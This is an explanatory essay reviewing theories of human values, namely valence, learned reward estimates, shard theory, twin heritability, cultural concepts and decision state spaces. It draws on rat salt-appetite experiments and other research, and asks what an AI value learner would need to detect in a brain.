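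He calls valence a "funny mixture" of a value function and a reward function. In a passage of *Valence & Normativity* that he rewrote in June 2026, he separates the two. The *valence guess* is an estimate, learned from experience, of the valence that a thought is about to have. The *actual valence* is the signal that determines whether the brain keeps or discards the thought. The brain usually accepts the guess, but an innate drive can override it, as when a hungry person tries an unpromising dish and finds it delicious.

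If no drive intervenes, the guess becomes the actual valence, and the brain then learns from that valence as if it confirmed the guess. Byrnes calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rat's estimates are different because real food corrects them on every trial. Presumably a person can go on liking an idea for years if no innate drive ever has much effect on its valence.

Byrnes thinks the guess is roughly a weighted average over the parts of a thought. The guess for a teddy bear on a bed depends on how much one likes teddy bears, fuzzy things and this particular bear. One obvious counterexample is that people who hate an army enjoy the thought of its defeat, although the army is part of that thought. Byrnes answers that innate social drives override the guess in such cases, but admits he hasn't worked out all the details. Until someone specifies those drives, this answer is a little too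 convenient, since an override could explain any thought whose valence differs from the weighted average.

Concepts acquire valence from what accompanies them. If one thing often leads to another, the estimated valence of the first moves towards that of the second, even when the sequence occurs only in thought. A child might hear "that's not fair" while angry that her brother got the bigger slice, and later feel satisfaction when a cheat is caught. In Byrnes's account, these feelings come from innate social drives, and the concept of justice, present on each occasion, gradually takes on their valence. Eventually the concept can motivate by itself. People become interested when told that a principle will bring justice to the oppressed, but if told that it will give everyone's trousers an even number of belt loops, they ask why that matters. A law or a political party can then acquire valence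 from its association with justice, much as the light acquired its value estimate from the lever.

Byrnes warns against reading the valence of a concept as a considered judgment. The word "capitalism" attracts him and repels a friend of his, but they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. The two disagreements mostly cancel out, so the friends tend to agree about specific economic policies. A machine that read only the concept's valence from their brains would record a sharp conflict of values and miss this agreement.

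### Sotala's concepts and Herd's critic

Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function through affect. He bases this definition on the argument that no brain can store a separate value estimate for every situation, so it has to group situations likely to bring similar rewards. He suggests that concepts do this grouping. His example from AI is a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it represented some screens as similar because they had similar expected rewards, although they looked quite different. It also separated screens that looked alike but had different expected rewards.

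Sotala proposes that affect carries these value estimates in the human mind, and affect does seem to track behaviour. In one study, high school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, the feelings that people associated with nuclear power predicted their support for it, independently of their general worldview. These are correlations, and people may come to feel good about nuclear power because they support it. The findings therefore fit Sotala's proposal but are weak evidence for it, and he says that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

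On his account, a concept has become an intrinsic value if it keeps its appeal after the original source of reward has gone, and is an instrumental value if it doesn't. Someone who took up running to win praise and still loves it when nobody is watching has acquired an intrinsic value. Plain temporal-difference learning can't produce this, because if the food stops coming for good, the estimates for the food, the lever and the light all eventually return to zero. Something else has to sustain an intrinsic value, and Byrnes's self-fulfilling guess is one candidate.

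In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the dopamine system, suggests that human "values" may be almost exactly what they are in reinforcement learning, estimates of discounted future reward. The difference is that people apply them to much more abstract representations. The critic that produces these estimates would consist mainly of the amygdala and related regions beneath the cortex. On this account, when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine.

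The direct evidence comes from animals and simple rewards. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a pellet, the light comes to trigger dopamine. If the pellet follows only half the time, the light triggers about half as much. Monkeys also release dopamine when they are about to find out about a coming drink of water, even though knowing will not change how much they get. Herd acknowledges that he is extrapolating from such cases to freedom. He also recognizes that a brain that rewarded itself for merely thinking about freedom would work badly, and he supposes that the critic learns to tell a daydream from a plan that will produce freedom.

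Herd likes this view partly because it would let engineers shape a brain-like AI's values. They could prompt the AI to think about human flourishing and then raise the critic's rating of whatever concepts were active.

A commenter on the proposal argued that what keeps a person away from heroin is stored in the actor, not the critic. Herd answered that the critic also contributes, because it gives a very low score to consequences such as withdrawal when the person imagines them. But he conceded that if the person never thinks of those consequences, they may take heroin because the critic predicts it will be wonderful. This concession weakens the proposal more than he suggests, since it means the critic has no single estimate for heroin. Its estimate depends on which consequences the person thinks of, and a value learner would still have to decide which estimate to trust.

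### A disgusting cue that rats came to want

Two experiments at the University of Michigan used salt to test whether learned estimates control what an animal wants. Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but they crave it when their bodies are short of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so researchers can induce this shortage for the first time in a rat's life.

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) reported the first experiment in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, and Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe its design in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The rats learned that one tone predicted a solution three times as salty as seawater, another predicted sugar water, and a third sound predicted nothing. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on motivational signals. Only the sugar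 tone made these neurons fire strongly. Injections then depleted the rats' sodium overnight. Next, the researchers played the sounds alone, so no rat had tasted salt while sodium-depleted. The salt tone now produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while responses to the other two sounds did not increase.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used levers as cues because a lever, unlike a tone, has a location that a rat can approach. When one lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite side predicted sugar. After at least 50 pairings, the twelve rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

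The researchers then gave the injections that produce salt appetite. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt. The first time it appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never produced anything. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored a third lever that had never predicted anything. After the rats' sodium levels recovered, the salt lever stopped attracting them and repelled them again, though less than it had originally. This change also came before they had retasted the concentrated salt.

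A cached estimate could not have produced this behaviour. The rats had had only bad experiences with the lever, so its stored value should have been negative when it first reappeared, and only new experience could have raised it. Ordinary planning does not easily explain the result either. A rat that planned by recalling how much it had enjoyed each outcome would have found only unpleasant memories of strong salt. Indeed, Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats failed to take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived.

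Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered *what* the lever predicted, a salty taste, and that their brains worked out afresh how much that taste was worth to a body short of sodium. Zhang and colleagues express this with a factor κ, which represents the current state of the body:

$$\tilde V(s_t)=(r_t+\log\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. In their simulations, the cue for salt has a learned value approaching −1.3. Raising κ to 5 adds its logarithm, about 1.6, which makes the value positive. They add a term instead of multiplying by a negative number because multiplication would turn the worst of several salt solutions into the best. The formula describes the reversal well, but κ has to be large only for cues that predict salt, so the brain must already know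 which cues those are.

The experiments were small, and sodium is a special case because rats have evolved a dedicated appetite for it. The results do not show that a person's attachment to justice is continually recalculated. But Dayan and Berridge regard the reversal as an especially vivid example of a larger class. In another example, researchers pair the cue for a food with illness while the food is absent, and the animal develops an aversion to the food.

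This result affects the three learned-value accounts differently. Sotala cites Tindell and colleagues as support because, under his definition, the affect of a concept varies with context. Byrnes can say that an innate drive overrode a negative guess, provided that the drive somehow received the information that the lever meant salt. Herd's proposal is hard to reconcile with the result if the critic's output is a cached number, but it fits if the critic can re-evaluate a predicted outcome using the current state of the body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a similar model, a reinforcement learner with a term that tracks how far the body is from its set points.

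A value learner that had recorded every estimate in these rats' brains the day before the injections would have wrongly predicted that they would run from the lever. To predict correctly, it would have needed the rule that assigns estimates in different bodily states. The same seems true of people. A person who wants lunch at noon but not at two has not changed values, and it would be odd to identify those values with the brain's estimate at either time.

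### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who worked on both salt experiments, has spent much of his career showing that the brain separates wanting a reward from liking it. He uses "wanting" for the pull of a cue or reward and "liking" for the pleasure of getting the reward, which researchers measure in rats from facial reactions such as licking the lips. Berridge and Robinson write in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that large and robust brain systems, including dopamine, generate wanting, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems and does not need dopamine. Smith, Berridge and Aldridge (2011), in *Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry*, found that signals for wanting and liking a sweet reward could change separately in the same circuit.

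Another experiment reported by Zhang and colleagues also separates wanting from prediction. Rats learned that a first cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. The first cue carried the most information about what was coming, the second drew the rats most strongly to the sugar dish, and the sugar gave the pleasure. The researchers gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waited a month for the lasting effects to develop. The drug selectively increased the response of neurons in the ventral pallidum to the second cue. It made the rats want the sugar more without making them predict more of it or enjoy it more.

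Addicts can feel an intense pull towards a drug even when they expect little pleasure from it and get little. This undermines any account that treats the brain's learned estimate of value as a single quantity. If the pull is the estimate that constitutes their values, they value the drug highly.

As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala proposes that the values that matter to people are those with a liking component, because wanting by itself looks more like a compulsion. Byrnes's valence is closer to wanting. In his example, someone who is cold goes upstairs for a sweater. The climb is not pleasant, but the person gets up because the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence. Two of the main accounts that place values in learned estimates would therefore have a value learner read different signals, and in the case of the addict those signals would point in opposite directions.

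Liking also has counterexamples. Someone who sits up all night with a dying parent does not enjoy it, but would be appalled if a machine concluded that it mattered little to them. Sotala can answer that affect belongs to the *concept*, so the thought of being there for a parent can feel right even if the night is miserable. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond the experiments. A rat licking its lips shows that a taste is pleasant, but provides little evidence about the feeling that accompanies the idea of duty.

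### Whether the brain computes values

All these accounts assume that the brain assigns amounts of value to options. In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that it may not, at least by default. Economic value in the strict sense is a quantity on a single scale that covers every kind of option. Many neurons fire more when an animal faces an option it prefers, but their firing might reflect something that is only correlated with value. Research on heuristics also describes ways of choosing that don't involve calculating a total. Hayden and Niv favour the view that animals learn policies directly. After a rewarded trial, for instance, a rat might become more likely to approach the lever without storing an estimate of the lever's value.

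If they are right, the brain contains no value estimates for a value learner to find. An observer could still use numbers to summarize regularities in behaviour, but those numbers would be part of the observer's description.

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, presents the opposing view. He uses "valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant side of feelings, which is not how Byrnes uses it. He reports a growing view among emotion scientists that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions. People imagine each option, respond with some degree of good or bad feeling, and generally choose the one that feels best overall. Carruthers thinks "common scale" may be more accurate, because largely separate brain networks handle good and bad feelings, although people can weigh one against the other. But some of the research he relies on is what Hayden and Niv want to reinterpret, so his survey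 cannot settle the dispute.

The salt experiments count against the simplest version of the alternative. A stored policy of retreating from the lever should have persisted, as should a stored negative value. Instead, something in the rat combined the lever, the memory of salt and the state of the body to produce a new response. The neurons that Tindell and colleagues recorded also fired about as much for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, as one would expect if both had a place on one scale. But this could still be a special mechanism for a few bodily needs.

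Herd mentions a finding that supports the sceptics. Four food pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal that has never received more than four, but only about 40% as much if it has recently received ten. He concludes that people are not maximizing any single quantity. A signal that rescales this way can guide learning well enough, but it is much less useful to an outsider trying to learn whether a person cares more about freedom than about food. The brain probably produces something like value estimates for simple food rewards, but the claim that one system scores both freedom and food on a stable scale is for now mostly extrapolation.

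### A currency for decisions

Even if the brain has a common currency, that currency need not be what people mean by their values. Byrnes compares valence to atoms. Bacteria are made of atoms, but someone who understood atoms perfectly would still have a lot to learn about bacteria. On his account, wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down after standing for too long are made of the same mental material. This explains how the two desires can compete to determine what a person does, but not why the person would call only one of them a value.

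Carruthers's own theory widens the gap. He argues that valence represents *adaptive* value, or how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. Measuring someone's valence would then give their brain's estimate of what is adaptive, and very few people aim for what is adaptive.

Defenders of learned estimates can answer that values are a particular product of the learning process. In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) proposes a model in which the brain considers several general aims and estimates how much innately rewarding experience each would bring across all the situations life is likely to present. The brain selects the aim with the highest estimate and from then on pursues it as an end in itself.

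In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. On the battlefield, conquest means charging the enemy, which has a 90% chance of being rewarding, while the other two aims mean running away, which has a 20% chance. In the public square, conquest again has a 90% chance, compared with 50% for philosophy and 30% for luxury. In the palace, luxury means drinking, which has the highest chance at 60%, while conquest means rallying the nobles for war, which has a 40% chance. If the three settings are equally common, conquest averages about 73% and each of the others about 37%. Alexander therefore adopts conquest, and he rallies the nobles in the palace even though drinking is more likely to be rewarding there.

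The numbers are invented and the model has not been tested against anyone's actual choices. But unlike a bare estimate, it captures how people hold to their values even when another option has a higher expected reward. It also changes what a value learner should look for. A machine that compared the expected rewards of Alexander's options in the palace would conclude that he valued drink. To discover that he valued conquest, it would have to identify the aim he had adopted, which came from estimates of reward but is no longer an estimate itself.

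## Values as shards, concepts and ways of dividing options

Perhaps a learned value need not be an estimate, since Alexander can keep the aim of conquest after the estimates that led him to it have changed. Shard theory identifies values with many learned dispositions, each active in particular situations. Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values lie mainly in concepts people absorb from their culture. Aronowitz thinks some values lie in how a person sorts options before choosing between them.

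### From a sip of juice to a plan

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers, proposed shard theory in 2022. They make three assumptions about the brain. First, most of its circuits start out roughly random, at least locally, and acquire their function through learning. Second, the brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict its sensory input. Third, it does reinforcement learning, and fairly simple innate circuits supply the reward. Pope and Turner credit Byrnes with much of this neuroscience.

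Their main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. At first the baby waves its arms, and by luck some juice reaches its tongue. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens the computations that led up to it, so the baby becomes a little more likely to grab a pouch the next time one is within reach. This disposition does nothing when the pouch is across the room. But if the baby happens to crawl over and drink, reward strengthens crawling towards visible pouches as well. As the baby's model of the world improves, it eventually includes the fact that pouches still exist when they are out of sight, and the child can plan to look for one in the kitchen. By then many small dispositions concerning juice work together, and Pope and Turner call the combination a juice *shard*. In general, a shard is an influence on decisions that past reward has formed and that is active only in some contexts,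 and the theory holds that a person's values are shards.

The innate circuits cannot identify which computation led to the reward. David Udell, in the overview *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests that they might follow a crude rule, such as strengthening everything that the brain has been computing for the past 30 seconds but was not computing just before. This would strengthen the search for juice along with an irrelevant kick of the leg. The kick seldom precedes reward again, so it never develops into a value. Computations that regularly precede reward keep getting stronger, and these might include responses to the colour of the pouch and the company of the parent who brings it. Shard theory therefore predicts that people acquire many values, none of which exactly matches what the reward circuit responds to.

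Shard theorists say that shards "bid" for plans, meaning that they change how likely a person is to carry them out. If a plan is likely to lead to juice, an active juice shard makes a child more likely to carry it out, while other shards may make the child less likely to. Neuroscientists describe the brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, in much the same way. Separate regions specialize in tracking prey, fleeing or attaching to a rock, and each sends a signal to the striatum, which holds back every behaviour except the one with the strongest signal. This similarity makes the idea somewhat plausible biologically, although people select from plans they have made up rather than from a few fixed behaviours, as a lamprey does.

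Bids can compete only if their strengths are on a common scale, so shard theory still needs something like a single currency at the moment of choice. But it has no stored number for how good juice is, which makes it similar to Hayden and Niv's proposal that animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth.

### Why a shard need not aim at reward

Reward created the juice shard, but the shard steers the child towards juice rather than reward. When the first reward arrived, the baby's brain was processing a pouch and a sweet taste. It had no concept of reward, so the reward could not have strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself. An older child may learn that a certain drug would produce far more reward than juice. But taking the drug would not lead to juice, so the juice shard does not motivate the child to take it.

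Udell applies this to a student with an offer from a prestigious law school. The salary would help with almost everything she wants, but she turns the offer down because she dislikes her own egotistical streak and expects life at the school to reward it. In shard theory's terms, her other shards have prevented rewards that would have strengthened the egotistical one. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people who know how strongly heroin acts on reward circuits still avoid it. These cases count only against the view that people simply maximize reward. Byrnes can explain the student's refusal just as easily, since the thought of becoming an egotist may have negative valence for her.

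Udell also describes a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully staying away from bars. On a sober morning, the drinker firmly wants never to drink again. Later, the sight of a bar activates a dormant shard, and the drinker goes in. If both tendencies are values, a machine that examined the drinker at only one moment would miss one of them. It would have to learn what activates each. Shard theory has no rule for deciding which should prevail.

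Udell also admits a gap in explaining how people become better at learning from their mistakes as they get older. A person may realize years later that a decision was foolish and change as a result, without any new reward or punishment. The innate circuits have no access to this improved understanding. He guesses that shards affect which memories the brain uses when it trains itself to predict, but he considers this underexplained. The gap is serious for a theory of human values, because many people would say that their most considered values came from this kind of hindsight.

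### What the genome can specify

Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome cannot connect a concept such as death or family directly to reward. If it could, people would have less need to learn their values.

Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the AI has no concept of a tree, and nobody knows which of its circuits will come to encode one. The engineer therefore can't write a program in advance to read off how many trees the AI believes exist. The same problem applies to a child's future concept of death. An innate detector for cute faces is possible because cells in the retina have predictable locations, but the neurons that will encode death, like those for birds in the mouse's cortex, probably differ between individuals. Turner infers that the genome cannot specify a circuit that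 fires when someone is thinking about death, about cheating on a partner, or about another person's higher status.

Turner uses people who have been blind from birth to argue against the idea that such concepts develop in roughly the same place in everybody, where a hardwired circuit could find them. Blind people's brains develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere unusual, and a circuit wired to the normal location would miss it. Yet blind people care about others. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at less than 4%. After a conversation, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8%, which he later cut to 3%.

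These odds seem too low if they are meant to cover indirect routes. Jan Kulveit, replying to Turner, points out that organisms regulated hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had anything like a cortex. Evolution could reuse those older systems, whose outputs reach the cortex as bodily feelings, and leave the cortex to learn which things in the world change them. Jacob Cannell proposes another route, which he calls proxy matching. An innate circuit detects something simple that usually accompanies the right target at a critical stage of development, and a learned circuit then takes over. In imprinting, for example, a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, although it has no innate concept of a mother. As one would expect, a gosling that sees a human first will follow the human. Byrnes's proposed sympathy circuit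 is a more elaborate solution to the same problem.

Turner could accept all these routes, because none of them requires the genome to locate a finished concept. But the routes let genes influence what people care about in much more detail than Pope and Turner suggest when they call the innate reward circuitry "crude". Byrnes also objects to that word. He guesses that describing the reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

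### Twins and the heritability of values

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticizes shard theory as a relatively "blank slate" view, one that attributes nearly everything in the mind to experience and very little to genes. He points out that genetic variants spread when they happened to build a better spine or retina, without genes having to scan a finished one, and he sees no reason why values should be different. Pope replied that he and Turner were arguing about how a fixed circuit can connect to a concept whose location depends on learning. His reply seems right, since the position of the spine does not depend on learning.

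Miller's evidence from twins is harder to answer. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The standard method assumes that both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same extent, which gives

$$r_{MZ}=A+C,\qquad r_{DZ}=\tfrac{1}{2}A+C,\qquad A=2\,(r_{MZ}-r_{DZ})$$

Here r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins. A is the *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait associated with genetic differences, and C is the share associated with the twins' shared environment. If scores for some value correlate at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, then heritability is 0.4, the shared environment accounts for 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

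*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and sorted the values along two dimensions, from concern for others to self-advancement and from openness to change to conservation. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Miller cites a heritability of about 40% for political values, and reports that religiosity, moral intuitions and vegetarianism are also heritable to some degree. For comparison, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of 17,804 human traits in 2015 and found an average heritability of 49%. The environment that siblings share typically had little effect.

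The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. Because the formula doubles the difference between the correlations, it also doubles any error in that difference. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example above, the true heritability is 0.3 instead of the estimated 0.4. People also tend to marry others with similar politics and religion, which makes their fraternal twins genetically more alike than the method assumes and the estimate too low. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives an extreme example of disagreement between methods, in which twin studies estimate the heritability of behavioural problems at 58% and surveys of genetic variants across the whole genome estimate it at 6%. Variants that the surveys miss may explain part of this gap.

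Even a perfect estimate of heritability would be easy to misread. In *Rethinking heritability*, Gamma and Liebrenz distinguish the technical concept, the proportion of a trait's variation in one population that is associated with genetic differences, from the ordinary biological idea of inheriting a trait. Having two hands is inherited in the ordinary sense, but its heritability is close to zero because most people with fewer than two have lost one through an accident. Likewise, a high heritability for conservatism would not mean that genes determine most of any one person's conservatism, or that a social upheaval would leave it unchanged. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes between guessing a person's adult traits from their family and asking whether an intervention could change those traits.

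Heritability also doesn't show how genes have their effect. Miller himself has published a study on the heritability of talking and texting on mobile phones, and he lists voter turnout among the heritable behaviours. Evolution cannot have built a circuit for either. Genes presumably influence something more general, such as sociability, and people learn the specific behaviours from experience. The same could be true of conservatism, and the twin data alone cannot rule it out.

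### Whether heritable rewards settle the dispute

Byrnes accepts the twin evidence and also believes that people learn their preferences from scratch. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that this kind of learning would produce the pattern that behaviour geneticists find. People inherit somewhat different reward functions. Over decades, they try out friends, jobs and ideas, and tend to settle on whatever their own reward circuits respond to.

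Parents have little control over this process because they do not control the child's reward. They might praise obedience a few times a day, without seeing the thoughts behind it, and the child may not enjoy the praise. A child who finds defiance rewarding might get that reward 3,000 times a day, each time at the moment of a defiant thought. When the child leaves home, the parents' influence fades, but the inherited reward function remains.

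Miller thinks shard theory implies that heritability should fall as experience accumulates, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes replied that he would expect a rise. For example, he argued, someone whose reward function disposes her to authoritarianism can't become an authoritarian while she is a sheltered child who has never heard the arguments for it. However, Miller also cites an analysis of 24 personality studies in which heritability fell slightly with age, which complicates both arguments.

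Miller and Byrnes also disagree about the cortex. Miller cites brain imaging studies that found heritable differences in structure throughout the cortex, which he takes to contradict the assumption that its circuits start out random. Byrnes replies that the assumption is only that they start out "locally" random. The designer of an image-recognition network decides how many layers it has and which parts connect, but the untrained network still cannot recognize anything. The genome might similarly set the large-scale wiring of the cortex and bias each region towards learning certain kinds of pattern. This defence works, but it allows genes to shape values without going through reward.

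There is some evidence that inherited temperament affects values. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) used a score that combines many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood. The score was associated with people's whole pattern of values. The association rose and fell around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of values, so that neighbouring values had similar associations. Genes that make people more sensitive to threat might well lead them to learn different values, but the study does not show whether these variants act on the brain's reward system. Genes could also affect values in other ways. For example, one commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a person with genes for a small, weak body would have more reason to learn to fear aggressive people.

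Heritable reward settings therefore reconcile learned values with the twin data, but they don't yet explain the data. Pope's rough guess is that genes account for about half the variation in any trait, including values. He says that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. The explanation would fit a heritability of 20% about as well as one of 60%, so the twin data are only a weak test of it. Byrnes also admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism.

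Knowing a person's genes would reveal only some of what they value. Byrnes likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things. His genes affect his sense of taste and perhaps which scenery he enjoys, but he would probably like the river a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.

### Learning that starts from the top

Shard theory explains how people come to value things largely by conditioning, the kind of learning in which reward makes a cue attractive or an action more likely. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with findings from psychology and neuroscience, and its main criticism is that people also learn in other ways.

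Reward can shape what people notice, much as shard theory predicts. In experiments that Anderson and colleagues reported in 2016, participants searched for coloured circles and earned money for finding certain colours. Those colours began to capture their attention automatically, most strongly in people who released more dopamine. But people can also decide what to attend to, and a different brain network seems to support this. Someone reaching for a carton of juice in an office fridge may remember that it belongs to a colleague, picture the colleague's annoyance, and stop. Such a thought connects situations that conditioning would have kept separate.

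A shard theorist can explain the colleague example. The theory already includes planning with a model of the world, and a shard formed by earlier friendships could count against a plan that upsets someone. The essay also concedes that conscious thought interferes only occasionally and often fails to change what people do, as when they diet. The objection is stronger when applied to how people acquire values. Children imitate others from infancy, and most of the concepts in an adult's long-term plans probably come from what other people said or did. A person can come to care about the treatment of farm animals after reading a single article. The article may only have extended an existing concern for suffering, but that explanation is less convincing for a child who adopts an entire religion from the adults around her.

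### Concepts learned from a culture

Millidge gives this social learning the central role. In a 2023 account, much of which he calls highly speculative, he argues that human values are primarily linguistic concepts.

A child hears a lot of talk about what is fair, selfish or brave, and the cortex first learns to predict this talk, much as a language model learns to predict text. In doing so it forms concepts such as honesty, whose relations to other concepts reflect how people in that culture use the word. The concept begins to influence behaviour only when the brain's reward system links it to reward. This happens partly through praise and blame, and partly because honesty is closely related to words such as "good", which already have pleasant associations. Habits of thought then form around the concept, and these can persist after the person has stopped believing in it.

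Millidge thinks culture has so much influence because basic rewards give little guidance in most of life. Hunger and cold produce strong signals, but a comfortable person may go for weeks without either. When no strong reward settles a choice, people ask what they *should* do, and the brain generates a plan that fits what it has learned about the word "should". Such a plan could move someone to act even if the brain hasn't estimated the reward it will bring.

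Liking can spread by association, as in Byrnes's account of justice. According to Millidge, when people keep hearing two political positions mentioned together, their brains come to represent them as similar, so approval of one carries over to the other even without a logical connection. Millidge thinks this is the basis of most propaganda and the reason opinions on unrelated issues cluster into ideologies. A book might change someone's values in the same way, by rearranging their concepts so that old feelings attach to new things.

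Byrnes agreed with a good deal of this, but saw no reason to give words a special role. He noted that when a word has two meanings, people can easily value the thing one meaning refers to and not the other, that some people struggle to put their values into words at all, and that people vary in how much they talk to themselves in their heads. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level representations in the cortex, which language shapes and mostly matches. This is a large concession, because once the concepts need not be verbal, his position comes close to Sotala's definition of values as concepts, with more weight on culture and less on the person's own history of reward.

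Byrnes also thinks that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating when hungry, so he rejected the idea that a warm and well-fed person is nearly free of innate reward. Millidge accepted that status brings innate reward, but maintained that people pursue it through more complex values. What counts as impressive varies greatly between a monastery and a trading floor, so culture would matter even if the drive to impress is as basic as Byrnes thinks.

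Twin studies measure little effect from the environment that siblings share, but this doesn't refute Millidge, because the studies compare people who mostly live in the same society. A culture that influences everyone equally produces no differences between families, so it adds nothing to C in the formula, however strong its influence. American attitudes to gay marriage changed enormously within a generation, which is far too quickly for genes to be the cause, though genes may have helped determine which Americans changed their minds first.

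### Masha's lunch

A culture can also shape the questions people ask before they choose. Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept its laws. She later became an atheist and now rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Her feelings, choices and unconscious thoughts fit her new convictions. Yet when she plans lunch, she asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She also thinks of days as starting at sunset and sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week. According to Aronowitz, Masha values a secular life but also still values aspects of her religious one.

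Masha's question divides up the possible lunches. Reinforcement learning calls such a division a *state space*, the set of situations and actions to which an agent assigns values. If she asked "spicy or mild?" instead, she might eat something different, even though the food in the shop and the pleasure it would give her were the same. An ideal reasoner could avoid this. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an option is equally desirable however one subdivides it. People cannot consider every possibility, so how they group possibilities affects what they do.

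The view that Aronowitz opposes, called *mere reflection*, is that these divisions only reflect values that reside in the reward system. For some machines it is true. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to get out of hedge mazes, fixes its rewards, and then looks for the most useful way for it to represent a maze. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed a measure of usefulness that can guide this search:

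$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-\mathrm{Cost}(c)$$

The value of a representation c is the expected utility U of the best plan π_c that the robot can make with it, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. A plain grid might allow plans worth 9 points with a penalty of 1, while a detailed three-dimensional scene allows plans worth 9.5 with a penalty of 6, so the grid is worth 8 and the scene 3.5. A robot that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, and one that clears the paths would need to represent the weight of the obstacles. Someone who saw only the robots' representations could guess their jobs. But anyone who knew their rewards and circumstances could work out the representations, so there is no need to locate the robots' values anywhere except in the rewards.

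Aronowitz argues that people differ from these robots in two ways. The first, *informational divergence*, is that people's state spaces provide information about their values that nobody could derive from their current rewards. The second, *causal divergence*, is that this information has intelligible causes in a person's history and surroundings, instead of being random. Given both, Aronowitz concludes that a person's divisions, like their rewards, are part of what it is for that person to value things, and calls this conclusion *partial constitution*.

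The evidence comes mainly from research on how people divide what they see into events. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often use one verb for the whole movement. In 2018 Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim showed videos to speakers of both languages and asked them to press a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction changed. Other boundaries, such as going indoors, are much the same for everyone.

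Such boundaries also become part of long-term memory, which people often fail to update when they learn something new. Aronowitz thinks this may be sensible, because redrawing every boundary after a change of values would take a lot of effort, which would be wasted if the values changed back. But Aronowitz found no experiment on whether a person's *former* values survive in how they now divide options, so Masha remains a plausible but invented example.

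### Values or traces

The French and German speakers are a problem for the argument. They divide events differently for an intelligible reason unrelated to their current rewards, yet it would be strange to conclude that French speakers value changes of direction. So being independent of reward isn't enough to make a division a value. Masha's question differs because her religious values produced it, but it could carry information about those values without being one itself, just as a scar carries information about an old injury. Aronowitz's case against mere reflection shows that the question does not derive from what Masha's reward system favours now, but it could still be a trace of what she used to care about.

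Aronowitz also considers what people ought to revise when the way they divide their options disagrees with their declared values. Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option that he believes will harm them least. When he buys windows, he compares single glazing with double, although he knows that the coating on the glass matters much more to birds, so he ends up with the wrong windows. If he keeps overlooking such distinctions, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds, and would allow him to become consistent either by changing how he divides his options or by caring less. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but after spending a lot of time with his brother, who knows all about them, he starts to notice out of habit what affects birds when he makes plans. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about them, but is not sure that others will find this intuitive.

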